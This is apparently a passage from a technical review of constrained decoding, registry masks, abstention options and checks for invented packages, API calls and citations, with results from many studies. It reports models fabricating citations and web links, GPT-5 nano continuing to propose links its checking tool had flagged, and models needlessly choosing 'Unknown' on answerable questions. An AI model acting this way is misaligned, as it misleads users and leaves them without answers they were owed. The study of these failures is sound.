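Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove in *Constrained Decoding* that masking can't make the right answer less likely if the list includes that answer and the prompt, preceding reasoning and expected format are the same with and without the mask. The formula for masked probability divides by the Z_t terms, and because each is at most 1, the division can't lower the right answer's probability. But the proof sets no limit on how much the wrong entries can gain. In the example with two entries, the right answer, B, rose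 from 36 to 40 percent, while A rose from 3 to 60 percent.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested eleven open models. In one task, a model had to join the last letters of four names. Llama 3 8B got 53.6 percent right when it reasoned freely and then gave its answer in JSON. Enforcing the JSON format made no difference, but also requiring exactly four letters raised the score to 71.0 percent. In one case, a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a, then answered `oya`, which the mask changed to `oyaa`.

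Some of the other gains reflect strict scoring. Without a mask, Gemma 2 9B scored 0 on GSM8K in JSON, because software could read only 0.2 percent of its answers. Nguyen and colleagues counted even correct JSON as unreadable if the model put it inside a code block, which many real systems would accept.

#### Reasoning before the constraint

Most of these results are consistent if we distinguish constraints on the reasoning from constraints on the final answer. On the last-letter task, Llama 3 8B scored 2.0 percent when it had to reason inside a JSON field and 71.0 percent when it reasoned freely first, though the same mask applied to its final answer both times. Qwen3-8B, however, did slightly better when it reasoned inside JSON (79.6 against 76.4 percent). Lee and colleagues also recovered most of the lost accuracy by letting models reason first, or by having them answer freely and reformat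 the answer in a second step.

The 25.3-point loss for Llama-3.1-8B doesn't contradict the proof, because the researchers had switched off separate reasoning and applied the grammar from the first token. A registry mask can avoid this loss because it only has to restrict the name. PackMonitor, for example, doesn't restrict the model's output until it writes `pip install`. Unrestricted reasoning helps less when it ends with an invented package, because the mask then forces the model to name a package that didn't appear in its reasoning.

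The proof also fails if the right answer isn't on the list. Whoever writes a constraint can therefore steer the output, regardless of what the user requests. In a small test by Nguyen and colleagues, the prompt asked whether a film review was "Positive" or "Negative", but the mask allowed only ten other words, such as "Good" and "Disappointing". Four models expressed the right sentiment in 76.0 to 85.8 percent of cases, compared with 81.6 to 94.6 percent without the mask.

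### Knowledge that free answers hide

A mask can also reveal knowledge that ordinary scoring misses. In *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models*, El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues (2025) used YAGO, a database of facts about people, places and things, to write 19,137 factual questions. For each question, software collected every entity that YAGO lists as an answer to questions of that type. A prefix tree then restricted the model to those names, each in one standard spelling. The model could give several names if the question had several answers.

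The constraint raised the F1 score of Llama-3.1-70B from 32.3 to 46.0 and that of Llama-3.1-8B from 20.8 to 33.0. The smaller model with the constraint did slightly better than the larger one without it. Part of the gain came from the scoring method, which counted unconstrained answers as wrong if they used another form of a name or added an explanation.

Other gains are harder to attribute to what the model learned in training. When asked what the Washington Square Arch in New York is made of, the unconstrained model answered "marble", while the constrained model gave the expected answer, "Tuckahoe marble". The exact type may have come from the model's training or from the list.

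To separate the effect of the mask from that of the short list, El Hamdani and colleagues also used one list of 3.6 million entities for every question. With this list, the larger model scored 35.8 and the smaller one 29.1. Most of the larger model's improvement therefore depended on narrowing the list to plausible answers, while the smaller model kept most of its improvement with the long list.

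On a subset of the questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 32.5 with the short list in the prompt and no mask, almost as high as the 33.0 it reached with the mask. Without the mask, it found more of the correct answers but also gave more wrong ones. Much smaller models gained little from the list in the prompt and sometimes did worse.

These results support the claim that free-form scoring underestimates what models know, though by less than the full 13.7 points for the larger model. They also show that valid names can still be wrong answers. Even with the short list, Llama-3.1-70B had a precision of 50.0 percent, so about half of the real entities it named were wrong.

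### Giving the model a way to decline

If a list contains only names, the mask blocks "I don't know" just as it blocks an invented package. The model has to choose an entry even when none is suitable. Adding an abstention option lets the model decline, but it may still choose an unsuitable entry, or abstain when a suitable one exists.

In *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026), Janghoon Lee measured this on tool selection, using three small sizes of Qwen3 in English and Korean. Each of the 200 requests came with two lists of ten tools, one with a suitable tool and one without. The prompt always told the model to answer "None" if no tool applied, and the mask allowed the ten names and "None".

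With the mask, the models chose the right tool more often in all six combinations of size and language. But when no tool was suitable, they declined less often in four of the six, and no combination showed a clear improvement. The drop was largest for the smallest model in English, which correctly declined 35.5 percent of the time, 29.5 points less than without the mask. In the other 64.5 percent of cases, it named a real tool that didn't suit the request.

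The mask raised accuracy by 7.7 points, averaged over both kinds of request, but it also turned some harmless answers into wrong entries. The count of 1,000 answers showed the same pattern.

The mask let the model refuse by answering "None" but blocked other refusals, such as a sentence explaining that no tool fits. Lee found that the share of probability the mask blocked at the first token strongly predicted whether a refusal would turn into a tool call when that share was above about 48 percent, but didn't predict it below that level. A developer could preserve more refusals by letting the model explain itself first and applying the mask only to the final choice, though Lee did not test this.

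Larger models also often choose an answer when none is right. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) removed the correct option from multiple-choice questions and told the models that they could answer "none". On one set of questions, eleven models still chose an option at rates ranging from 12 to 97.5 percent. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the lowest rate on every benchmark in the study, but it chose an option for 17 percent of the unanswerable questions on a reading test and 54 percent on a medical one.

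A model can also make the opposite mistake and decline to answer when the answer is available. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) added "Unknown" to the permitted answers for true-or-false logic questions. Accuracy fell by 19.8 points on average, and three models chose "Unknown" 34.5 percent of the time, often for questions they had answered correctly before. Adding the same option to multiple-choice questions made little difference.

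The wording of the option to abstain may also matter. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) distinguishes an instruction to abstain when unsure from one to abstain when no choice is correct. A model restricted to a registry needs the second instruction, because it can be confident that no listed package does what the user wants.

Suppose the developer adds an abstention option to the mask in the 1,000-request example. Of the 40 answers that would have contained invented names, 30 become abstentions, 5 become right and 5 become wrong entries. The model also abstains in 10 of the 60 cases where it would have named a wrong entry, and in 27 of the 900 where it would have been right. This gives 878 right answers, 55 wrong entries and 67 abstentions. Compared with the mask alone, the option removes 30 wrong entries but loses 37 right answers. A plain lookup check, with 900 right answers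 and 60 wrong entries, might well be preferable.

A developer can measure these rates by running each test request twice, once with the right entry on the list and once without it. The other entries need to be realistic. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) reports a test of this kind on two small models that identify animals in photographs. With the right species removed, both models chose "none of the above" almost every time when the remaining options came from unrelated subjects. When the options were other bird species, in a version of the test without species names, one model chose it only 3.2 percent of the time and the other 17.7 percent. A registry search returns the entries most similar to the request, so a model choosing among its results usually faces the harder version.

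## Real packages and functions that do not do the job

The count of 1,000 requests sorted packages into right and wrong without a stated definition of "right". For code, an entry is *relevant* if it exists in the installed version and performs the task when used the way the code uses it. The definition also covers functions and their parameters, the settings a function accepts.

PyTorch 2.0 no longer has `matrix_rank`, but calls to it worked a few versions earlier. Whether the same line of code works therefore depends on the PyTorch version, which a list of package names doesn't include.

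A model can also call the right function with real parameters that don't do the job. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Matplotlib, a Python plotting library. The model was asked for a horizontal stem plot, which draws a line from an axis to each data point. Without a mask, it called the right function, `stem`, but with a parameter that did not exist, `use_line_collection`. With a mask, it used `linefmt`, `markerfmt` and `basefmt` instead. These exist, but they set the style of the lines and markers, so the plot stayed vertical. The model needed to set `orientation`. Older versions of Matplotlib did accept `use_line_collection`, but it wouldn't have turned the plot either.

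*Identifying and Mitigating API Misuse in Large Language Models* (2025) defines misuse more narrowly, as a call that breaks a function's documented rules or its commonly expected usage, and warns that such a call may not fail immediately. The stem plot broke no rule but wasn't what the user wanted.

Models are poor at telling library versions apart because their training text mixes code from many releases. *LibEvoBench* (2026) tested models on major versions of popular Python libraries and found most models "effectively version-oblivious". Models also use deprecated functions, which maintainers advise against and may later remove. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) cites earlier work that found they did so at rates of 25 to 38 percent across eight Python libraries.

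### Fewer invented packages, but not always more useful ones

Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, tried to measure whether recommended packages were useful as well as whether they existed. They took the 1,000 most popular packages for each of Python, JavaScript, Ruby and Rust, and used GPT-4o-mini to turn each package's description into a programming request. Eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters then recommended packages for the 4,000 requests.

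The researchers checked the names against registry lists from March 2026, plus the modules that come with each language. Python's `os` and `json`, for example, are not on PyPI because every Python installation includes them. Counting such modules as invented would have raised the measured Python rates by up to 9.4 percentage points.

The table shows the share of recommended packages that did not exist, averaged over the 32 combinations of model and language. The last column comes from a second test, in which the prompt contained a false name.

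| Defence | What it does | Ordinary prompts | False name in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Samples as usual | 29.7% | 73.2% |
| Greedy decoding | Always takes the most likely token | 25.6% | 74.7% |
| Contrastive decoding | Favours tokens that score higher than in a weaker model | 29.8% | 74.8% |
| DoLa | Compares scores from the model's late and early layers | 38.0% | 84.9% |
| Active layer-contrastive decoding | Makes DoLa's comparison only at selected tokens | 33.8% | 81.1% |
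| Nudging | Takes tokens from a second model when confidence is low | 26.5% | 73.8% |
| Self-refinement | Asks the model to revise its answer | 25.6% | 59.9% |
| Retrieval | Adds registry entries to the prompt | 18.1% | 59.3% |

These defences change how the decoder picks tokens, add text to the prompt or ask for a revision. None of them blocks unlisted names, as the mask built by Liu and colleagues does, and none brings the rate near zero. Retrieval did best, with the lowest rate in 19 of the 32 combinations. For JavaScript, however, it raised the rate for seven of the eight models, and the average increase across all eight was 12.7 points. Djire and colleagues suspect that the npm index, or the way they searched it, caused the increase.

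#### The Package Utility score

A model can lower its rate of invented names by recommending almost nothing, or by naming real packages that have nothing to do with the request. The Package Utility score is meant to expose both. For request i, let G_i be the set of packages the model names and R_i a reference set of relevant ones. The useful packages are those in both sets, U_i = G_i ∩ R_i. Precision is |U_i| / |G_i|, recall is |U_i| / |R_i|, and the score combines them like an F1 score:

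PU_i = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2|U_i| / (|G_i| + |R_i|)

If nothing useful is named, the score is 0.

Suppose a user wants to extract tables from a PDF, and the reference set contains five PDF packages, including `pypdf`. The model suggests `pypdf`, `requests`, `pillow` and the invented `pypdf-tables`. Only one of the four is useful, so the score is 2 / (4 + 5) = 0.22. If a mask replaces `pypdf-tables` with `pyyaml`, the share of invented names drops from 25 percent to zero, but the score stays at 0.22. It would rise to 0.44 only if the replacement were another package from the reference set.

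Each reference set contained 1, 2, 5 or 10 packages. Djire and colleagues started with the package behind the request and added those with the most similar descriptions, as measured by a language model's embeddings. Similarity between descriptions is a rough measure of relevance, because nobody ran code to check whether the packages could do the task. A lookalike such as `tabula` might count as relevant because its description also mentions tables, while a suitable package might be left out because its description is vague.

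With only the original package in the set, recall averaged 23.4 percent, so most answers left out the package behind the request, even though all these packages are popular. Some of those answers were probably fine, since several packages can often do the same job. With ten packages in the set, recall fell to 2.7 percent and the average score fell from 15.5 to 4.3 out of 100. Much of that drop comes from the measure itself, because an answer that names three packages can include at most three of the ten, even though a user may need only one.

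A fifth reference set consisted of the packages the same model used when it wrote complete code for the request. The average score rose to 21.0, but this mainly measures how consistent a model's outputs are with each other.

Greedy decoding reduced invention and had the highest utility under all five definitions, so both can improve together. Self-refinement produced the same share of invented names, 25.6 percent, but had lower utility. That share also doesn't show how many real packages the models named. For Python, nudging cut the share of invented names from 24.7 to 21.3 percent, but the number of real packages named fell from about 60,000 to 14,000. Shorter lists aren't necessarily worse, but nudging also scored below greedy decoding on utility. When the models wrote whole programs, contrastive decoding reduced both invented and valid packages. The utility comparison appears to leave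 out retrieval, where it would have been most interesting.

#### When the prompt contains a false name

For the second test, the researchers collected 2,000 package names that models had invented for Python and JavaScript, and wrote prompts telling the model to install and use them. They reused the names for Ruby and Rust. Averaged over the four languages, the share of invented packages rose by 20.6 to 58.1 percentage points, depending on the model. Gemma 3 4B, one of the better models on ordinary prompts, had the largest rise.

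Retrieval or self-refinement gave the lowest rate in 29 of the 32 combinations. Methods that only adjust token choice hardly helped, which makes sense because a false name in the prompt is a very likely continuation, and the model's scores contain no sign that it is missing from the registry.

A registry mask would have blocked every one of these names, but when a user requests a package that doesn't exist, no entry in the registry is relevant. The useful reply is to say that the package doesn't exist and perhaps suggest a real one, so the list would need an option to abstain.

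### From packages to functions

Code that uses an installed package has to call its functions, and the list of valid names changes with almost every line. Agrawal, Kanade and colleagues (2023), in *Monitor-Guided Decoding of Code LMs with Static Analysis of Repository Context*, took this list from the tools that suggest completions in a code editor. When a model writing Java reaches the dot after an object, the software works out the object's type, looks up its fields and methods, and masks all other names. In one example, models wrote `host` and `port` for an object that had neither, but with the mask, a small model used the names the project defines.

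On 1,420 methods from real Java projects, the mask raised the share of SantaCoder's code that compiled from 60.0 to 73.0 percent, counting the best of six attempts. With the mask, SantaCoder, which has 1.1 billion parameters, outperformed the much larger text-davinci-003 without one, at 62.7 percent. But the average share of each original method that SantaCoder reproduced before its first deviation rose only from 32.1 to 34.3 percent. This measure is harsh, because different code can be just as good. Still, Agrawal and colleagues conclude that testing and human inspection remain necessary.

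They also tried richer rules, such as requiring the right number of arguments or forbidding a program to read a file after closing it. Such rules cover part of how a function works as well as whether it exists, though the trial had only ten examples.

Later findings differ on how much such constraints help. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) enforced a programming language's type rules, which cut compilation errors by 75.3 percent on one benchmark and 52.1 percent on another and increased the number of programs that passed their tests. Biagiola (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, found that models do significantly better without a constraint if it blocks some valid code. The losses reached 97 percent, often because the decoder began generating unlikely code and ran out of time.

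#### A grammar built from documentation

Miranda-Pena and colleagues encountered incompleteness with Python libraries. Their software converted the documentation embedded in each library into a grammar of permitted functions and parameters. They applied this grammar to three small models on three benchmarks that require libraries and include tests. In the table, "imaginary features" means the share of answers that failed because of a missing module, import or attribute, or a wrong type.

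| Benchmark | Model | Imaginary features: no mask | Mask | Passed tests: no mask | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | Gemma 2 2B | 10.4% | 12.6% | 5.9% | 6.3% |
| DS-1000 | Granite 3B | 10.4% | 6.7% | 8.9% | 6.5% |
| DS-1000 | Qwen3 8B | 6.7% | 6.6% | 34.2% | 29.9% |
| Odex | Gemma 2 2B | 5.4% | 4.8% | 23.5% | 20.8% |
| Odex | Granite 3B | 8.9% | 8.2% | 18.0% | 18.6% |
| Odex | Qwen3 8B | 6.0% | 4.4% | 33.2% | 28.3% |
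| BigCodeBench | Gemma 2 2B | 22.2% | 18.1% | 10.0% | 11.5% |
| BigCodeBench | Granite 3B | 18.4% | 21.2% | 16.0% | 12.7% |
| BigCodeBench | Qwen3 8B | 7.6% | 8.2% | 40.9% | 38.5% |

The mask reduced imaginary features in six of the nine cases, though in one of them by only 0.1 points. The pass rate rose in three cases and fell in six, never changing by more than 5 points. Both measures improved in only two cases.

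The mask missed some invented parameters, which a sound mask should have removed, because it covered only calls that include the library's name or its usual abbreviation. One program imported `CountVectorizer`, a text-processing tool, directly and gave it a `punctuation_pattern` parameter, which doesn't exist. The grammar never checked that call. It was also too strict in places, treating a correct use of `int32`, a number type in the TensorFlow library, as an error because the documentation didn't mention it. Miranda-Pena and colleagues blame such gaps for some of the lower pass rates. They add that the model scores some valid alternatives so low that it won't write them even when the grammar allows them.

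### Calls to web services

Web services offer a cleaner test because many publish a complete list of the requests they accept. A program uses a service such as Slack by sending a request to an *endpoint*, which combines a web address with a method such as GET or POST. An OpenAPI specification lists the endpoints and the parameters each accepts in a machine-readable format.

In *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026) turned these specifications into masks. After the model writes a method, the mask permits only addresses that support it, and after the address it permits only that endpoint's parameters, with values of the right type. The model can't close the parameter list until it has included all the required ones.

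The main benchmark has 395 tasks, one for each endpoint of Asana, Google Calendar, Google Sheets and Slack. The model writes the whole call in one version, and fills in only the parameters in the other, where the endpoint is given.

| | Illegal calls: no mask | Mask | Correct calls: no mask | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole call | 31% | 0% | 13% | 28% |
| Parameters only | 39% | 0% | 26% | 57% |

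Illegal calls are calls to nonexistent endpoints in the first row and calls with nonexistent parameters in the second. Without the mask, the averages for whole calls cover the 17 open models that produced at least some working code. With the mask, they cover 23 models, several of which produced none without it. For the 16 models in both groups, the share of correct calls rose from 12 to 32 percent, which is larger than the gain in the published averages.

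The detailed results for those 16 models also show what replaced the nonexistent endpoints:

| Outcome | No mask | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| Right endpoint | 38% | 45% |
| Real endpoint, but the wrong one | 22% | 36% |
| Nonexistent endpoint | 31% | 0% |
| No working code | 8% | 19% |

The mask cut invented endpoints by 31 points. On net, about 7 of those points became right endpoints, 14 became real but wrong ones, and the rest became code that didn't run. These measurements show the same pattern as the count of 1,000 requests, with errors that a lookup could have caught turning largely into errors that it can't.

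Correct calls still more than doubled, because the mask helped far more with parameters than with the choice of endpoint. When the endpoint was right, the whole call was right about a third of the time without the mask and 71 percent with it. A specification leaves few options for the parameters once the endpoint is known. But the right endpoint depends on what the user's request means, and the mask has no information about that.

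A search of the specification put the right endpoint among its top five results for 95.2 percent of tasks. Adding those results to the prompt while keeping the mask raised the average for whole calls to about 40 percent. But models tended to use whatever parameters they saw in the results. For example, every Asana endpoint accepts `opt_pretty`, which makes replies easier to read during debugging, and the models often added it to tasks that didn't call for it. When the endpoint was already in place, adding retrieval to the mask lowered the average from 57 to about 49 percent.

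The masks also didn't enforce rules that the specifications state only in prose. A description in Google Calendar's specification limits a page of results to 250 entries, but the machine-readable part sets no such maximum, so the mask allows a request for 1,000.

All the constrained models date from 2024 or earlier and were not trained to follow instructions, so newer ones would probably choose endpoints better. Maninger and colleagues also built 28 tasks from real GitHub code, and the models did much better on these even without the mask. The mask raised the average on these tasks too, although 6 of 23 models got worse at writing whole calls.

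### What type checks, execution and tests catch

Developers have other ways to find a wrong entry. A type checker compares each call with what the library declares, without running the code. Running the code shows whether it fails, and a test compares its result with the expected one. *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* describes a system that uses several such checks in sequence.

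In the 2026 paper, the model writes code from official documentation, but the code remains provisional until it has compiled and a further step has compared it with the task.

Type checkers find many invented functions, but they depend on what the library declares. Pyright, a widely used Python checker, caught 55 to 70 percent of the errors in DS-1000 answers and 16 to 41 percent in BigCodeBench answers. Miranda-Pena and colleagues then inspected 200 library failures from each benchmark by hand and judged that tools of this kind could at best catch between 48.5 and 77 percent of them. In one undetected failure, the code used the `choice` function from NumPy, a numerical library, to pick at random from a list of coordinate pairs. The function accepts only a one-dimensional list, and a list of pairs has two dimensions, but NumPy's declarations don't include that rule.

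Running the code exposes the NumPy mistake if execution reaches that line. It doesn't expose code that runs without an error but does the wrong thing. On DS-1000, 76.8 percent of GPT-4's answers ran, but only 47.7 percent passed the tests. When the researchers had another model, o3-mini, repair the failures, the share that ran rose by 8.5 points and the share that passed rose by 1.6 points.

The code also has to be run with the right library versions. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) runs each task twice, once with older library versions and once with newer ones, and keeps only tasks where GPT-5.4's solution fails in at least one run. A developer who tests only on a laptop with old libraries could miss a failure that occurs on a server with new ones.

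The table applies these checks to four wrong entries.

| Wrong entry | Type check | Running the code | Ordinary test |
|---|---|---|---|
| `use_line_collection`, in a version without it | Yes, if the checker knows the version | Yes | Yes |
| Coordinate pairs given to NumPy's `choice` | No | Yes | Yes |
| Vertical stem plot instead of a horizontal one | No | No | Only if it checks the orientation |
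| Encryption with a constant key | No | No | No |

Tests can also reject good code. A program can set a plot's title in more than one way, but some benchmark tests check only one place for it.

The mistake in the last row of the table is the hardest to catch. A program that encrypts every message with one key written into its code still encrypts and decrypts correctly, so it passes a test of those two steps. In *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes*, Lu, Spero and colleagues (2026) looked for mistakes of this kind in Java programs that AI models wrote for 12 security tasks, such as storing passwords and checking a website's certificate. Among programs that compiled and used the required library, 58.5 percent of those by Llama 3.3 70B misused a security function, as did 36.6 percent of those by GPT-5.5 with reasoning switched off.

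Adding relevant documentation and examples to the prompt lowered these rates by 22 to 33 points when the search compared meanings rather than just words. Giving GPT-5.5 descriptions of known mistakes worked even better, and Lu and colleagues found no misuse in 1,016 valid programs. But those descriptions came from the same earlier study that supplied the criteria for judging the programs, so the result is little evidence that the method prevents mistakes nobody has recorded.

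## Real sources that do not support the claim

A program that calls the wrong function often fails when run, but a citation to the wrong source produces no error. Users of a citation tool that can name only real sources still need to know whether those sources support what it writes.

### Four properties of a citation

A reliable citation has four properties:

- *Existence*: the source is real.
- *Accurate details*: the authors, title, year and identifier all belong to that source.
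- *Support*: the source contains evidence for the sentence that cites it.
- *Reliance*: the model used the source to write the sentence.

Suppose a chatbot writes that AI writing tools caused a twelvefold rise in invented references in medical papers, and cites a letter to *The Lancet* by Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026), *Fabricated citations*. The letter exists, and the chatbot gives its authors, title, volume and pages correctly, but the letter doesn't support the claim that AI tools caused the rise. According to *Practical Neurology*, the analysis measured the rise but could not determine its cause, which might also include deliberate misconduct or paper mills (businesses that sell fake research). The chatbot also didn't rely on the letter if it wrote the sentence from its training and only then looked for something to cite.

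A model can also misread a source it relied on, or write a sentence first and then attach a source that happens to support it. A reader can check whether a source supports a sentence by comparing the two, but the finished text contains little evidence of whether the model relied on that source to write the sentence.

### How many references are invented

Existence is the easiest of these properties to measure at scale. Zhao and colleagues took their 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. They searched for each title in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large catalogues of papers, then tried Google Scholar for the titles they had not found.

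Some titles of real sources fail to match because the reference is garbled or no catalogue covers the source. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the failure rate from before ChatGPT as a baseline and counted only the later increase above it. Their estimate of 146,932 invented references in 2025 assumes that the trend up to August continued until December. It covers the four collections as a whole and doesn't identify which references are invented.

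By August 2025, the excess was 0.21 percent of references on bioRxiv (biology preprints), 0.27 percent in PubMed Central (biomedical journal articles), 0.39 percent on arXiv (preprints, mainly in physics, mathematics and computing) and 1.91 percent on SSRN (social science working papers). Most of the affected papers had a few invented references among many real ones. This fits Zhao and colleagues' proposed explanation that authors accept some of a model's suggestions without checking them.

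The estimate is probably too low. The audit accepted a title as real if several papers had cited it, so an invented title could pass once enough authors had copied it. Zhao and colleagues also found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that match no real publication and exist only because papers cite them. An invented paper can therefore get into a catalogue just by being cited, whereas a slopsquatter has to register an invented package.

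Topaz and colleagues used a different method to check the references in 2.5 million open-access papers in PubMed Central, dating from January 2023 to February 2026. Of the 125.6 million references, 97.1 million had a PubMed identifier, the number that the PubMed database gives each article. Software compared the title in each of these references with the title on record for that number. When the two differed, and a language model judged that the difference wasn't just formatting, the software searched four databases for the cited title.

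Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one invented reference rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Based on three reviewers' checks of a sample of 500 entries, the team estimates that 91 percent of the references its system classed as invented were in fact invented. The team did not estimate how many invented references the system missed.

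The audit by Topaz and colleagues probably missed most invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that PubMed Central had 8,140 of them for August 2025 alone, twice what Topaz and colleagues found in three years. The likely reason is that Topaz and colleagues excluded references without a PubMed identifier, and papers that don't exist usually have none. Both audits date the sharpest rise to mid-2024. The date for the Topaz audit, a *Lancet* letter, comes from Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

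### What a DOI lookup would have caught

The method in the *Lancet* letter needs a record to compare with each reference, so the invented references it caught presumably carried the identifiers of other, real papers. It caught them by comparing titles, whereas a lookup that checked only whether each identifier existed would have accepted them.

*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) classifies 100 invented citations that GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software, found in papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. In 4 of them, the main fault was a working identifier that led to a different paper, and in another 29 this was a secondary fault. For example, one citation credits Alex Wang and four others with a paper on few-shot learning, but its preprint number leads to a paper with a different title and different authors.

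An existence check would therefore have passed about a third of the 100. This figure is rough because Ansari did all the classification alone and often combined this label with "total fabrication", which by definition rules out a real identifier.

Comparing titles isn't always enough. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 30 references with invented details in 14 papers on computing education. One of these references has the title, venue and DOI of a real paper but lists prominent researchers in the field who did not write it, so only comparing the authors would reveal the mistake.

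In other cases the citation has no DOI to look up. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) found that models sometimes write invalid DOIs, which a lookup would catch, but under one kind of prompt they frequently omitted the DOI or wrote "n/a". Software then has to search by title, and invented titles are often close paraphrases of real ones.

The table shows how three checks of increasing strictness treat five faulty citations.

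| Citation | DOI exists | Title matches the DOI's record | All details match the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented DOI | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| No DOI | Cannot check | Cannot check | Cannot check |
| DOI of another paper | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Right DOI and title, wrong authors | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Correct reference to a paper that doesn't support the claim | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

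Stricter checks also reject more real papers. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) examined references that checking software had failed to verify in AI survey papers. Of these, 5.1 percent were entirely invented, while 78.5 percent cited real papers but had been garbled when software extracted the text from a PDF. A journal that rejected every unverified reference would mostly reject genuine ones.

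Zhao and colleagues believe that citing real papers for claims they don't support is more common than citing invented papers, and harder to detect. No lookup in the table catches this error.

### Search assistants and research agents

Many AI assistants now search the web before they answer and cite the pages they find. A deep research agent searches many times and writes a long report. The sources should all be real if software copies each address from the search results, but a model can still invent an address if it writes the address itself.

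Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested links from ten such systems. Depending on the system, 5.4 to 18.5 percent of the links did not open, and 3.0 to 13.3 percent also had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Rao and colleagues class the links with no copy as invented, though some may have been real pages that the archive never copied.

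The dead links also give a rare clue about whether a system relied on the pages it cites. A system that copies addresses from a slightly outdated search index will sometimes cite a page that has since disappeared, and the archive will often have a copy of it. The archive had copies for 65 percent of the dead links from OpenAI's deep research agent, but for none of those from GPT-4.1 and three other OpenAI models with web search, which suggests that these four models made the addresses up. But each of the four supplied only 296 to 402 links, so the pattern depends on at most a few dozen dead links per model.

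Dead links are fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that checks whether a link works and told them to correct their answers. The share of broken links fell from 4.9 to 0.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 6.1 to 0.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 16.0 to 0.6 percent for GPT-5.1. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had flagged, and 7.5 percent of its final links were broken. Software that automatically removed flagged links would not depend on the model to act on the tool's results.

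#### Working links to pages that don't support the claim

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) measured whether cited sources exist and whether they support the claims, using the same reports for both. Fourteen models with web search wrote the reports in answer to 130 research questions. For each citation, software tested whether the link opened, and a language model then judged whether the page was on the same topic as the cited sentence and whether it supported the facts in it. The table shows seven of the models.

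| Model | Link opens | Page is on topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

GPT-5.4 had the best links of the seven, but the judge found no support for more than half of its cited sentences. Even a perfect existence check would not have improved its results.

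The method probably makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to every uncited sentence before it, even ones the model may not have meant it to cover. When the judge was uncertain, it counted the sentence as unsupported. It read only the first 5,000 characters of a page when deciding whether the page was on topic. If the same limit applied when it judged support, it would have treated facts further down the page as missing.

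More searching made the cited sources less likely to support the models' sentences. Onweller and colleagues varied how many tool calls two of the models could make. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported sentences fell from 80.0 to 57.9 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 78.6 to 16.7 percent for GPT-5.4. Links still worked and pages were still on topic at least 92 percent of the time. Onweller and colleagues think the models mix up facts when they have too many pages to combine. Another explanation is that longer searches may lead to more detailed reports, whose sentences contain more facts that can fail the test.

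#### Citing the wrong one of several sources

A source list can contain the evidence for a sentence while the citation points somewhere else. Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, measure this with two tables that have a row for each statement i in an answer and a column for each source j. In the first, C_ij is 1 if the statement cites the source and 0 if it doesn't. In the second, F_ij is 1 if the source supports the statement, whether or not the statement cites it. Then

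citation accuracy = Σ C_ij F_ij / Σ C_ij

citation thoroughness = Σ C_ij F_ij / Σ F_ij

In their example, an answer contains seven citations, four of which point to a source that supports the statement. There are ten supporting pairs of statement and source altogether. Accuracy is 4/7, or 57 percent, and thoroughness is 4/10, or 40 percent.

The study tested nine public systems on 303 questions in August 2025. Of these questions, 168 were debate questions, and experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology supplied the other 135. The table gives the results for the deep research agents and for GPT-5 with ordinary web search. The last column counts only statements relevant to the question.

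| System | Citation accuracy | Statements that no listed source supports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 79.1% | 12.5% |
| YouChat deep research | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity deep research | 58.0% | 97.5% |
| Gemini deep research | 50.3% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5 web search | 31.4% | 58.9% |

GPT-5's deep research mode did far better than its ordinary search, so weak support isn't inevitable in these tools. The figures for some other systems need caution. Perplexity's answers averaged about 30 statements and 6 citations. Its 58 percent accuracy implies three or four supported statements per answer, but the last column shows that almost none of its relevant statements had support. Both can be true only if nearly all the accurate citations belonged to statements that the judge considered irrelevant. For Gemini, the paper's text gives an accuracy of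 40.3 percent, ten points below the figure in its table.

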